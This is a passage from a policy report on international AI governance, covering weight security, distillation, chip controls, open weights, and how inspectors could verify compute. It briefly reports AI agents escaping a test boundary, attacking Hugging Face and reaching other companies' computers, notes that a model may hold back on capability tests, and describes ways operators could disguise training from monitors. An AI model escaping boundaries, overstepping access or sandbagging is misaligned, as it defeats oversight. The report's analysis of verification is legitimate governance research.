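The developer of a closed model has to keep others from stealing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security by the attackers each would probably stop. The lowest would stop amateurs, the middle one criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the highest a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. An agency could use such a scale to match each model's protection to its danger. The models a hostile government would most want to steal would need the highest level.

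The size of the file makes theft a little harder. If a developer limited the data leaving a building to 10 megabits a second, copying 1.05 terabytes over the network would take almost ten days, and someone might notice. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive. Weights are also stored in more than one place. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so protecting their weights also depends on the staff and equipment of several cloud companies.

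Outsiders can hardly judge how good this protection is, because describing the defences in detail would help attackers. The incidents of 2026 offer some indirect evidence. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, and Biometric Update reports that Anthropic's systems reached other companies' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. In both cases a leading developer failed to keep software inside a boundary it had set. Protecting weights also requires keeping software inside a boundary, although neither incident was a theft of weights.

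A stolen model loses its value as others catch up. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a thief gains roughly that much time over people who wait for a free download. Protecting weights matters most when a model is far ahead of the rest or has a dangerous capability that no open-weight model has.

### Distillation

Distillation spreads a capability without anyone copying the weights. A competitor sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to someone else's model against the owner's terms.

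In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give another model worked examples to learn from. Others had Claude grade answers so that its grades could guide another model's training.

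The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is not unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by finding the same prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. Companies that resell access helped hide the traffic by mixing it with ordinary requests, and one ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

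These figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check the account data behind them. The company also used the episode to argue for export controls, which would hurt its Chinese competitors. None of the three accused labs had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The argument became diplomatic in July, when Michael Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public only 15 days before K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That is a good answer to the suggestion that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's answers, but a weaker one to the claim that Fable helped in the final stages of training, which can be short. Fable also had users earlier in June, before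 a suspension that month, so the window for distillation was longer than Xian implied.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Distillation would explain this, but so might training on web pages that contain Claude's answers.

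The US cyber defence agency extended the charge to six Chinese companies in September. China's commerce ministry called it "groundless" and a pretext for monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry had also argued, in response to the claims about K3, that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It had a point, since the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate some of the early training data for its own Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot had, however, published the weights of the model Thinking Machines used so that others could use them.

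Even the highest of RAND's security levels would not stop distillation, because the information leaves through the service that the developer sells. An agency could require developers to check who their customers are and to warn each other about suspicious accounts. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared such information since April 2026. These measures make large campaigns slower and more expensive, but can't stop them completely while the model is open to millions of customers. Distillation depends on the answers the stronger model gives, so a dangerous skill that a developer restricts to a few trusted customers should be harder to copy than a general one.

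### Does a copy still need chips?

Supporters of an agency reply that a copied model cannot run without chips, so whoever controls the chips keeps some control over the model. How true this is depends on what the holder wants to do with the copy.

Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its weights to process each fragment of text, although the whole model has to be in memory. Each weight it uses needs one multiplication and one addition, so a fragment takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. If the chips reach a tenth of their top speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, a server with eight chips would process about 7,700 fragments a second, or 665 million a day. That is enough for about 66,000 people if each needs 10,000 fragments a day for questions and answers together.

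Retraining needs more memory than running the model. Ordinary methods store about 16 bytes for each weight, including the data used to update it, so retraining the entire model would take about 17 terabytes of memory, or 15 servers. The table shows how many chips different uses of the same file need. The figures for large services are daily averages, so a real service would need spare capacity for busy hours.

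| Use of the copied model | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Running it for a small group | 8 |
| Serving 1 million people a day | 120 |
| Retraining all its weights | 120 |
| Serving 100 million people a day | 12,000 |

A service for 100 million people would probably be too big to hide, based on Scher and colleagues' estimates of which sites governments can find. It would also have to advertise, so inspectors could start their search at its website. The supply of chips can limit a service of this size, even when the model's own developer runs it. Forkast reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions to Kimi K3 within 48 hours of its release because demand for chips was so high. But after a developer publishes the weights, other companies with chips can offer the model too.

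The reply is weakest when a criminal gang has a single copy. Eight chips would cost roughly $250,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give for the H100, or the gang could rent them. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million fragments per attempt at its simulated network attack. By the estimate above, one server could process six attempts of that length a day. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, an attempt would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

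Chip controls also become less useful as smaller models improve. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. An agency cannot register every gaming computer. Chip controls give it more influence over further training of a copied model, because retraining all the weights of a very large model takes a cluster well above the draft agreement's limit. But some methods change only a small part of the model and need much less hardware, so the agency could obstruct major improvements more easily than minor ones.

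### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer can switch off a hosted model, which customers use over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone reported a way around their protections. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

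The suspension shows that a government can withdraw a frontier model from every customer by ordering one company to do it. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have had little effect, because anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the model. This kind of control would be very useful to an international agency, provided that the developer's government gave the agency that power or used it at the agency's request.

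Withdrawal can also be clumsy. The suspension order concerned foreigners but cut off Americans too, and Biometric Update notes that it raised questions about the government's evidence and how anyone could review it. Withdrawal also does not undo earlier distillation, since competitors keep the answers they have already collected. A hospital in another country that relied on one of these models would have lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington, and would have had a good reason to choose an open-weight model next time.

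### The case for open weights

AISI worries about the misuse of open-weight models but also describes their benefits. Users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular jobs and rely on them not to change. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work on how models function, needs access to the weights.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also cheaper than Claude Fable 5, at $15 rather than $50 for a million text fragments of output, according to Fortune. Several American companies have built products on Moonshot's models or use them for simpler work. In July 2026, dozens of startups asked the Trump administration not to rush into banning or strictly limiting foreign models, The Straits Times reports.

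The benefits of open weights may be greatest in countries with few chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres and only 30 of those had the processors needed for AI. A government elsewhere cannot train its own frontier model, but it can download a smaller one and adapt it to local languages and needs. Without that option, it has to send its citizens' data to a foreign company.

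Gomes also argues that restrictions can make people less safe. Users who can't get a model openly may turn to unofficial copies or to suppliers in countries with weaker rules, where regulators see less of what they do. The argument is plausible, but his evidence is mostly chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of security managers knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools at work. Neither shows how many people would seek out a dangerous model if its developer didn't publish it. Gomes does not want unlimited openness, and favours an international institution something like the IAEA, with chips that can prove what they are running.

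Defenders of computer systems use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated and says the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. He says hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

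They could both be right about different users. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, but many hospitals are still waiting to replace old software. Whether publication favours defenders therefore depends on how many organisations resemble Hugging Face, and also on what the model can do. A model that finds flaws in software helps the owner repair them, but one that gives detailed help with a biological weapon is much less useful to defenders. This suggests publishing most models and holding back the few whose capabilities mostly help attackers.

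### What an agency could still do

The best time to control a model is before its first release, when the fewest people have access to it. An agency could set a security standard for each level of danger and require developers to meet it before training begins. If the agency waited for the finished model's test results, someone might already have copied the weights. Even if the developer later published the model, the rule would give the agency time to examine it first.

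An agency could also require tests before publication. The case for placing the burden of proof on the developer is stronger for publishing a model than for hosting it, because a developer can still correct a hosted model or switch it off. The treaty by Scholefield and colleagues leaves unclear who bears the burden when tests are inconclusive. An agency could resolve this by letting the developer keep hosting the model under observation while delaying its publication.

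The tests would have to cover modified versions that other people might make, as well as the version the developer intends to release. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. Anyone testing a model before publication would need to try harder and leave a margin for later improvements. They should also compare the model with those that anyone can already download. Refusing publication does little for safety if an equally dangerous model is already available, but mistakenly approving the first model of its kind could do great harm.

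Choosing which models to test is hard. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have missed several of the strongest open-weight models of late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. The limit of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have covered both. Review before release matters most for open-weight models, but the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models has so far left them out, according to The Next Web.

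A narrower rule might avoid the need to test every model. Federico Fusco, of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, proposed in November 2026 that developers confidentially notify a regulator when a model has serious cyber skills and could foreseeably expose others to attack. As Biometric Update describes it, the developer would then assess the risk, reduce it and give different users different levels of access. Smaller developers with harmless models would have no extra duties. The proposal does not require a licence, but it relies on someone recognising the dangerous skill in time.

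The agency would also give defenders more time. OpenAI and Anthropic already give selected security specialists earlier or fuller access to their most capable cyber models, and can revoke it. This lets the specialists find and repair flaws before similar skills become available to everyone. They have four to seven months to do so, according to AISI's figures. If an agency persuaded every developer to wait another six months before publishing a model with dangerous cyber skills, the specialists would have ten to thirteen months.

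Extra months help only if repairs reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so attackers could learn about a flaw from its repair. A software company that took weeks to deliver each fix would waste much of the extra time an agency had given it. The agency could therefore pair any delay in publishing weights with targets for how quickly companies distribute important repairs.

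For a delay to work, every developer near the frontier of open-weight models must also cooperate. If even one published as soon as its model was ready instead of waiting the extra six months, defenders would have only the four to seven months they have now. Several of those developers are in China, so an agency without Chinese members could delay publication by Mistral AI but not by Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek.

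## What inspectors could check

Every control described so far, from a chip registry to a delay before publishing weights, needs someone to check whether states and companies comply. For AI hardware, this takes six steps. A state declares its chips, and inspectors confirm where they are and that none is missing. The inspectors then find out what kind of work the chips do, check a sample of that work in detail, and look for sites the state did not declare.

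Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of methods for these steps. A "high" rating means they know of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means a method is politically intractable or technically very difficult. The times below cover design and installation, and assume that governments want the system as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates, which date from 2024.

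| Step | Method | Rating and time | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the chips | Registry of owners and locations | High, under 1 year | Size and place of each site |
| Confirm where they are | Timing of replies to known servers | High, 2 to 4 years | Rough location |
| Confirm none is missing | Counting chips on site | High, under 1 year | Layout and equipment |
| Tell what kind of work they do | Limits on traffic between groups of chips | High, under 1 year | Volume of traffic |
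| | Power readings compared with a recorded baseline | High, under 2 years | Patterns of use, and code for a short time |
| Check a sample of the work | Recomputing it in a trusted data centre | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Code, data and weights, if security fails |
| Look for undeclared sites | Satellites and informants | High, under 1 year | Whatever the observer can find |

A method can get a high rating and still miss some cheating. Satellites are rated highly because they already exist, although they are poor at finding small sites.

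### Declaring and counting the chips

The IAEA already asks nuclear facilities for something similar to a chip declaration. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. One of these tools is the physical inventory listing, in which a facility itemises its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The AI version would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling.

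Krawec rates this idea low for feasibility, whereas Scher and Thiergart rate a chip registry high and estimate that it would take less than a year. They largely agree about the method, but Krawec marks it down because nobody has the authority to demand such reports, while Scher and Thiergart assume that governments would provide that authority. Krawec's low rating is therefore weak evidence against an agency, because an agency would supply the missing authority.

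Voluntary reports, which Krawec rates medium, could start sooner. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They could add summaries of the compute they used, known cases of misuse and the findings of outside audits. Under a similar IAEA scheme, countries can report trade they have no duty to declare, or report monthly instead of yearly. A company that wanted to hide something would leave it out, so these reports are most useful for comparison with other evidence.

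To check a declaration, inspectors would visit the site, read the identifiers of randomly chosen chips and compare them with the list. Cameras pointed at the racks and joint monitoring of the entrances would show whether anyone had moved chips between visits. Arms control treaties provide a precedent for this kind of monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls on-site inspection "currently deployable", but points out that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. It also cites a judgment that the most demanding audits, which would combine visits at short notice, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

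Inspectors could cheaply check a site's declared chip count against its electricity use. The 29,000 chips in the earlier training example should use about 40 megawatts, including their cooling and other equipment. If a site that had declared 29,000 chips drew 50 megawatts, inspectors would want to know what was using the other 10. The comparison is harder in a building that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers, because their normal consumption varies.

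A count reveals much less than inspecting the software, but it still requires foreign inspectors to enter the building. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published at Oxford in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections cause fewer security problems.

### Checking location from a distance

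Inspectors can also use a chip's response time to help verify its location without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key to prove its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. In optical fibre, where signals are about a third slower, the limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away.

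The response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and a server, because a slow connection can only make the chip look farther away than it is. Measurements from several servers narrow the area in which the chip could be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a trial on a rented chip in which 169 probes responded. One response time was physically impossible for the probe's registered location, probably because the register was wrong, and the method discarded that result.

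According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), advanced chips already have the features needed for a location check, and manufacturers could add the check through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. The US export control agency could then periodically ask exporters or owners for a reading. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a chip with suitable security hardware could protect some privacy by measuring its own distance and reporting only that it was in a permitted area.

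The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could use another machine to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a capable government, which helps explain why they allow two to four years for a method that is simple in principle. The chips may also need an internet connection, which the owner of a secret military data centre is unlikely to provide.

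*5G CATS* (2026) calls this timing method the state of the art. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location checks, but Nvidia's monitoring service is optional. Such systems report only whether a chip is inside the permitted area, and an exporter, regulator or inspector has to act on the result.

### Telling training from inference

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, enforcing a rule about large training runs requires them to distinguish training from inference, preferably without reading the developer's code. Electricity use is one clue. In ordinary large-scale training, chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference serves many users whose requests arrive at different times, so its power use has no such regular cycle.

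Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to detect the rhythm of AI training from a meter on a building's power supply, even when the rhythm's speed drifts. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, and the operator never has to touch it. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1 per cent of observations without a main training run.

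Even that rate would produce almost three false alarms a day at an innocent site, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore allowed only one false alarm in a thousand runs when monitoring over a whole day. They tried eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs over a day.

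In small-scale training, the best disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. If the same increase applied to the run in the earlier example, the operator would need between 56,000 and 106,000 chips instead of 29,000 to finish in 100 days, and a larger site is easier to find. But all the power readings came from a simulation, so the method has yet to be shown to work in a real data centre. It also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, and other kinds of work can have such a cycle.

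The best hardware evidence from 2026 comes from a single chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of inference, training and idle time. The test applied an idea from Scher and Thiergart. An inspector first watches the operator run permitted work and records the chip's current. The inspector then monitors only the current, and investigates when it no longer resembles the recording. This method needs no examples of forbidden work, which helps because a detector trained on such examples may fail on a new disguise. In one earlier study that Kimpson cites, detection fell from 98 per cent to 43 per cent against the hardest disguise.

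Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which the operator switched between training and permitted inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 29,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings or investigate only alarms that several chips shared.

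The model in the test had 168 million weights, over 6,000 times fewer than Mistral Large 4, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. The recording of permitted work is another weak point. Inspectors would soon notice if they had left out some kind of permitted work, because the monitor raises the alarm almost constantly when that work runs. But if the operator slips forbidden work into the recording, the monitor may learn to accept it and give no warning. Inspectors can test the monitor with known training, but Kimpson found that this would not expose every such failure.

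These tests are meant to identify what type of work a chip does. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats a related question as open: how well power readings can limit the amount of hidden work.

### Watching the network

Scher and Thiergart think limits on network traffic are especially promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. A group could still run a model that answers questions, because text contains little data, but the slow connections would make it hard to combine groups for a large training run. The method requires special networking equipment, cameras and visits, but inspectors never have to see the code.

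At the speed estimated earlier, a group of 128 H200 chips running Mistral Large 4 would process about 123,000 text fragments a second. At four bytes each, these need only half a megabyte a second, so inspectors might cap the group's outside traffic at one megabyte a second. The gradients that groups exchange in training would come to 2.1 terabytes for this model, and one exchange would take 24 days under that cap.

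The limit is weaker against newer training methods. Compression as strong as that used for Covenant-72B would cut one exchange from 24 days to about four hours, and groups could train separately for long periods between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such advances might defeat the method. A tighter cap would help but would also slow legitimate work, especially with images and video, which take up far more space than text.

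Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that two rival governments could both trust. It would tap every connection and process the traffic for later checks. So far the device exists only as a schematic design. Joint monitoring of traffic might also reveal a model's weights leaving the building.

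### Recomputing a sample

Power use and network traffic give a rough idea of what chips are doing. To check an exact claim, inspectors can repeat some of the work. The operator keeps a log of the code, data, settings and regular copies of the weights, which together are enough to reproduce each segment of the work. The operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the log before learning which segments they will check, so that nobody can rewrite it later unnoticed. The inspectors then pick segments at random, run them again on computers they trust and compare the results.

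Repeating a computation can give a slightly different answer even when the operator is honest, because chips round numbers and add them in varying order. A dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on this variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that the operator report the details that determine the rounding along with each answer. The recomputed answer should then match exactly, which makes the check pass or fail.

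Even a small sample can be powerful. Suppose that 1 per cent of the declared work is false and inspectors recompute 300 random segments. Each segment has a 99 per cent chance of being honest, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If an operator falsified about 1 per cent of the segments in its computing records, inspectors who recomputed 300 segments chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering the deception. The size of the data centre hardly affects that chance. If each segment were one minute of inference on a server with eight chips, a site with 29,000 chips would produce about 5.2 million segments a day, and a single server could recompute the 300 in five hours.

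The share of false work matters far more. If only 0.1 per cent were false, inspectors who checked 300 segments would have a 26 per cent chance of finding any of it, and they would need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent. A large hidden run is much easier to catch. At a site with 300,000 chips, the 29,000-chip run in the example would use about a tenth of the capacity, and checking 30 random segments would give inspectors a 96 per cent chance of finding it.

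These figures assume that a false segment always fails the check. If it failed only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 segments and 1 per cent false work would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. Inspectors must also choose the segments themselves, from a log that accounts for all the chips' time. This accounting is difficult because developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an honestly declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would need to know how much of such a gap was normal and show that the unexplained remainder was too small for a forbidden run.

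Sampling cannot reveal undeclared chips, however many segments inspectors check, because they draw the sample from the operator's log. If a government declared ten data centres and hid an eleventh, inspectors could recompute every calculation from the first ten, find no mistakes and learn nothing about the eleventh. The 95 per cent is the chance of finding a lie in the declaration and does not measure whether the declaration is complete.

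### Inspecting without learning secrets

Recomputation requires inspectors to see the developer's most valuable information. The code and weights might reveal how to build a competing model, and for a military system they could be among a government's best-kept secrets. But if inspectors see less of this information, they have to take more on trust.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often stand in for technology that is not ready. If nobody trusts a chip's reported location, an inspector can go and look. If inspectors cannot tell training from inference by power readings, they can read the code. Scher and Thiergart therefore believe states could verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon, although most of the methods they describe would take years to develop. However, the methods available soonest tend to expose the most information.

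Harack and colleagues looked for ways to reduce that exposure, and made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

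One study found that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware. It also found that rules for AI-enabled weapons and other mobile devices would remain very hard to verify, for political as well as technical reasons. According to the study, governments can improve the prospects for later agreements by starting research and policy work now, which would lower costs and ease security concerns.

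One proposal for data centres relies on a neutral site that the parties would build and guard together. The operator would first hand over cryptographic commitments, digital fingerprints that fix the contents of a file without revealing them. Later it would send the files themselves to the neutral site, whose computers would check that they matched the commitments and run the agreed tests. The other side would see only the result, such as "no training run above the limit". Scher and Thiergart rate a jointly trusted data centre as medium, with one to six years of preparation.

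The commitments could come from the AI chips themselves or from separate equipment on the network. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to hide data even from the people running the machine. Using it would be quick, but rivals would have to trust a very complicated chip that one of them may have designed. Nobody can check the full structure of such a chip without destroying it. New security features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

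Harack and colleagues think separate equipment could be ready in as little as several months of focused work. It can be simple enough to make with older manufacturing methods, and rival governments could test it or even produce it together. They admit the cost and difficulty of using it on a large scale are still unknown. Their estimate therefore seems to fit a first version better than a worldwide system. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for sensors that record chip activity, partly because factories would have to make so many.

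The two reports, both of which Aaron Scher worked on, appear to disagree about what is possible today. Harack and colleagues say states cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres but could after five years of serious effort, while Scher and Thiergart are hopeful even about an early start. The difference is mostly about secrecy. An agreement could start early if governments let inspectors into the buildings and, where necessary, the code, but if governments insist on protecting military secrets, it will probably have to wait for the neutral data centre.

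### Looking for undeclared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail, because smaller sites are harder to recognise. Inspectors can monitor known chips one at a time, so a lower limit makes that work more expensive but not impossible.

Cooling equipment often reveals a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look too large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test on satellite images, a program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This is only one public study,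 and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records also make large sites easier to identify than small ones. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, so inspectors could investigate them one by one. A site that uses a hundredth as much is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary businesses. Factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily all day, so inspectors would still have to investigate what a large user does with its electricity.

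If the compute required fell threefold a year, the 40 megawatts in the earlier training example would shrink to 4.5 in two years, and the site would probably escape notice. An operator who tried to conceal a site might hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Sales records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 78 per cent of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If those were all H100s, they could support about 34 runs like the one in the example. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to trace. Once an agency had found the existing stock and could track every new chip from the factory, it would not have to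 repeat the whole search.

Krawec's most feasible proposal, an AI version of an IAEA database, would also help here. The IAEA's database automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity, and it updates twice a day. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. Independent researchers could build the AI version without permission from any government or company. It would miss anything that left no public trace, but it could reveal contradictions, such as a building permit for a data centre that no state had declared.

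### Whistleblowers

Employees might know about a hidden site or a false log even when instruments show nothing unusual. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower schemes and interviews to be effective, and think governments could set them up in less than a year. A whistleblower scheme would need a safe way to report and protection from punishment. It could uncover almost any kind of breach, but it might also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

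Large projects are more likely to be exposed by whistleblowers. If each employee independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 40 per cent with 10 employees and over 99 per cent with 100. But employees do not decide independently, and a government that can frighten one can probably frighten the rest. A small, carefully chosen team may stay silent for years. Harack and colleagues value whistleblower schemes because they are quick to set up, but consider them too unreliable to be the main support of an agreement.

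### Which rules are easiest to verify

The easiest rules to verify concern things that inspectors can see and count. An agency could ask for a list of every site above 10 megawatts, confirm the number of chips at each and monitor the entrances with existing methods. It could also confirm that a data centre was switched off, because chips that are shut down draw no power. A temporary halt is therefore easier to verify than a rule that lets some work continue, although the halt would also stop useful services.

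Checking a limit on large training runs at declared sites is harder but looks achievable within a few years. Power readings, traffic limits and recomputation have different weaknesses, so an operator would have to defeat all three at once. The IAEA also compares several sources of information, and Krawec recommends the same for AI. The 2026 experiments are encouraging, but a test on one chip and a simulated data centre are far from a system inspectors could rely on against a hostile state.

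Small runs are among the hardest to control. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s, but even a hundred chips in a shipping container are almost impossible to recognise from outside. Inspectors could enforce a limit this low only if they had tracked nearly every chip since it left the factory. Decentralised training makes control harder still, because several small sites can train one model together.

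Better algorithms are harder still to detect. A researcher can work one out on a whiteboard and email it to a colleague. Inspectors could track where the leading researchers work, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for exposing secret projects, but this would not show what they had discovered. A rule against certain kinds of research would therefore depend largely on informants and on inspectors reading the code of large training runs.

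The purpose of inference may be the hardest thing to verify, even at a declared site with perfect logs. Suppose a customer asks a model to find flaws in a bank's software. Inspectors can recompute the answer to confirm which model produced it and that the log is accurate. But they would need to know who the customer is to find out whether they work for the bank or plan to rob it. The company that sells the service is much better placed to check that than an international inspector.

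## Who could do the inspecting

An agency could have good instruments and full legal rights and still lack people able to use them. It could train engineers and technicians to count chips, which resembles accounting for nuclear material. Judging what a model can do is a newer skill, and many of the people who have it already work for the companies the agency would inspect. The rest could probably earn more at those companies than at the agency.

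### Counting chips and judging models

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six systems of oversight and gives the IAEA its top mark for accountability, because nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure the composition of uranium. These inspectors do not need to be as capable as what they inspect, but Rost argues that inspectors of AI capabilities do. Rost adds that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

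The point about tests is hard to dispute, because a model that fails to break into a computer in a hundred attempts may succeed with better instructions or tools. The claim about inspectors is less clear, because "as capable" could mean as capable as the model's makers or as the model itself.

Inspectors can find fault with a developer's work without being able to repeat it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report that covered the risk of its models automating AI research, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed that part. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and question framing in a survey about use of the model. The reviewers needed to understand surveys and AI research, but not how to build Claude.

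How much skill inspectors need also depends on who has the burden of proof. If a developer must show that its model is safe, inspectors can look for holes in its argument. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices this way, and Rost rates its accountability as strong too. If the agency must show that a model is dangerous, its inspectors have to draw out the dangerous ability themselves, which takes skills much closer to the developer's.

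It is more worrying if inspectors are less skilled than the model they are testing. They can confirm that a cyberattack works, even one they could not have written, by checking whether it gains access to the target system. But if the attack fails, they may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the skill or held back.

Rost presents these patterns as hypotheses. One person devised the framework and rated every case, and six cases cannot show whether oversight is weak because the AI is too capable or because the institution is badly designed. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute gets the lowest mark for its power to correct or stop a model because developers cooperate with it voluntarily. Parliament could change that even if the institute hired no more scientists.

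### What existing bodies have

The table compares two international inspectorates with three public bodies that deal with AI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The staff and budget figures are rounded and date from about 2023 to 2025, so they show the bodies' relative size better than their current staff and budgets.

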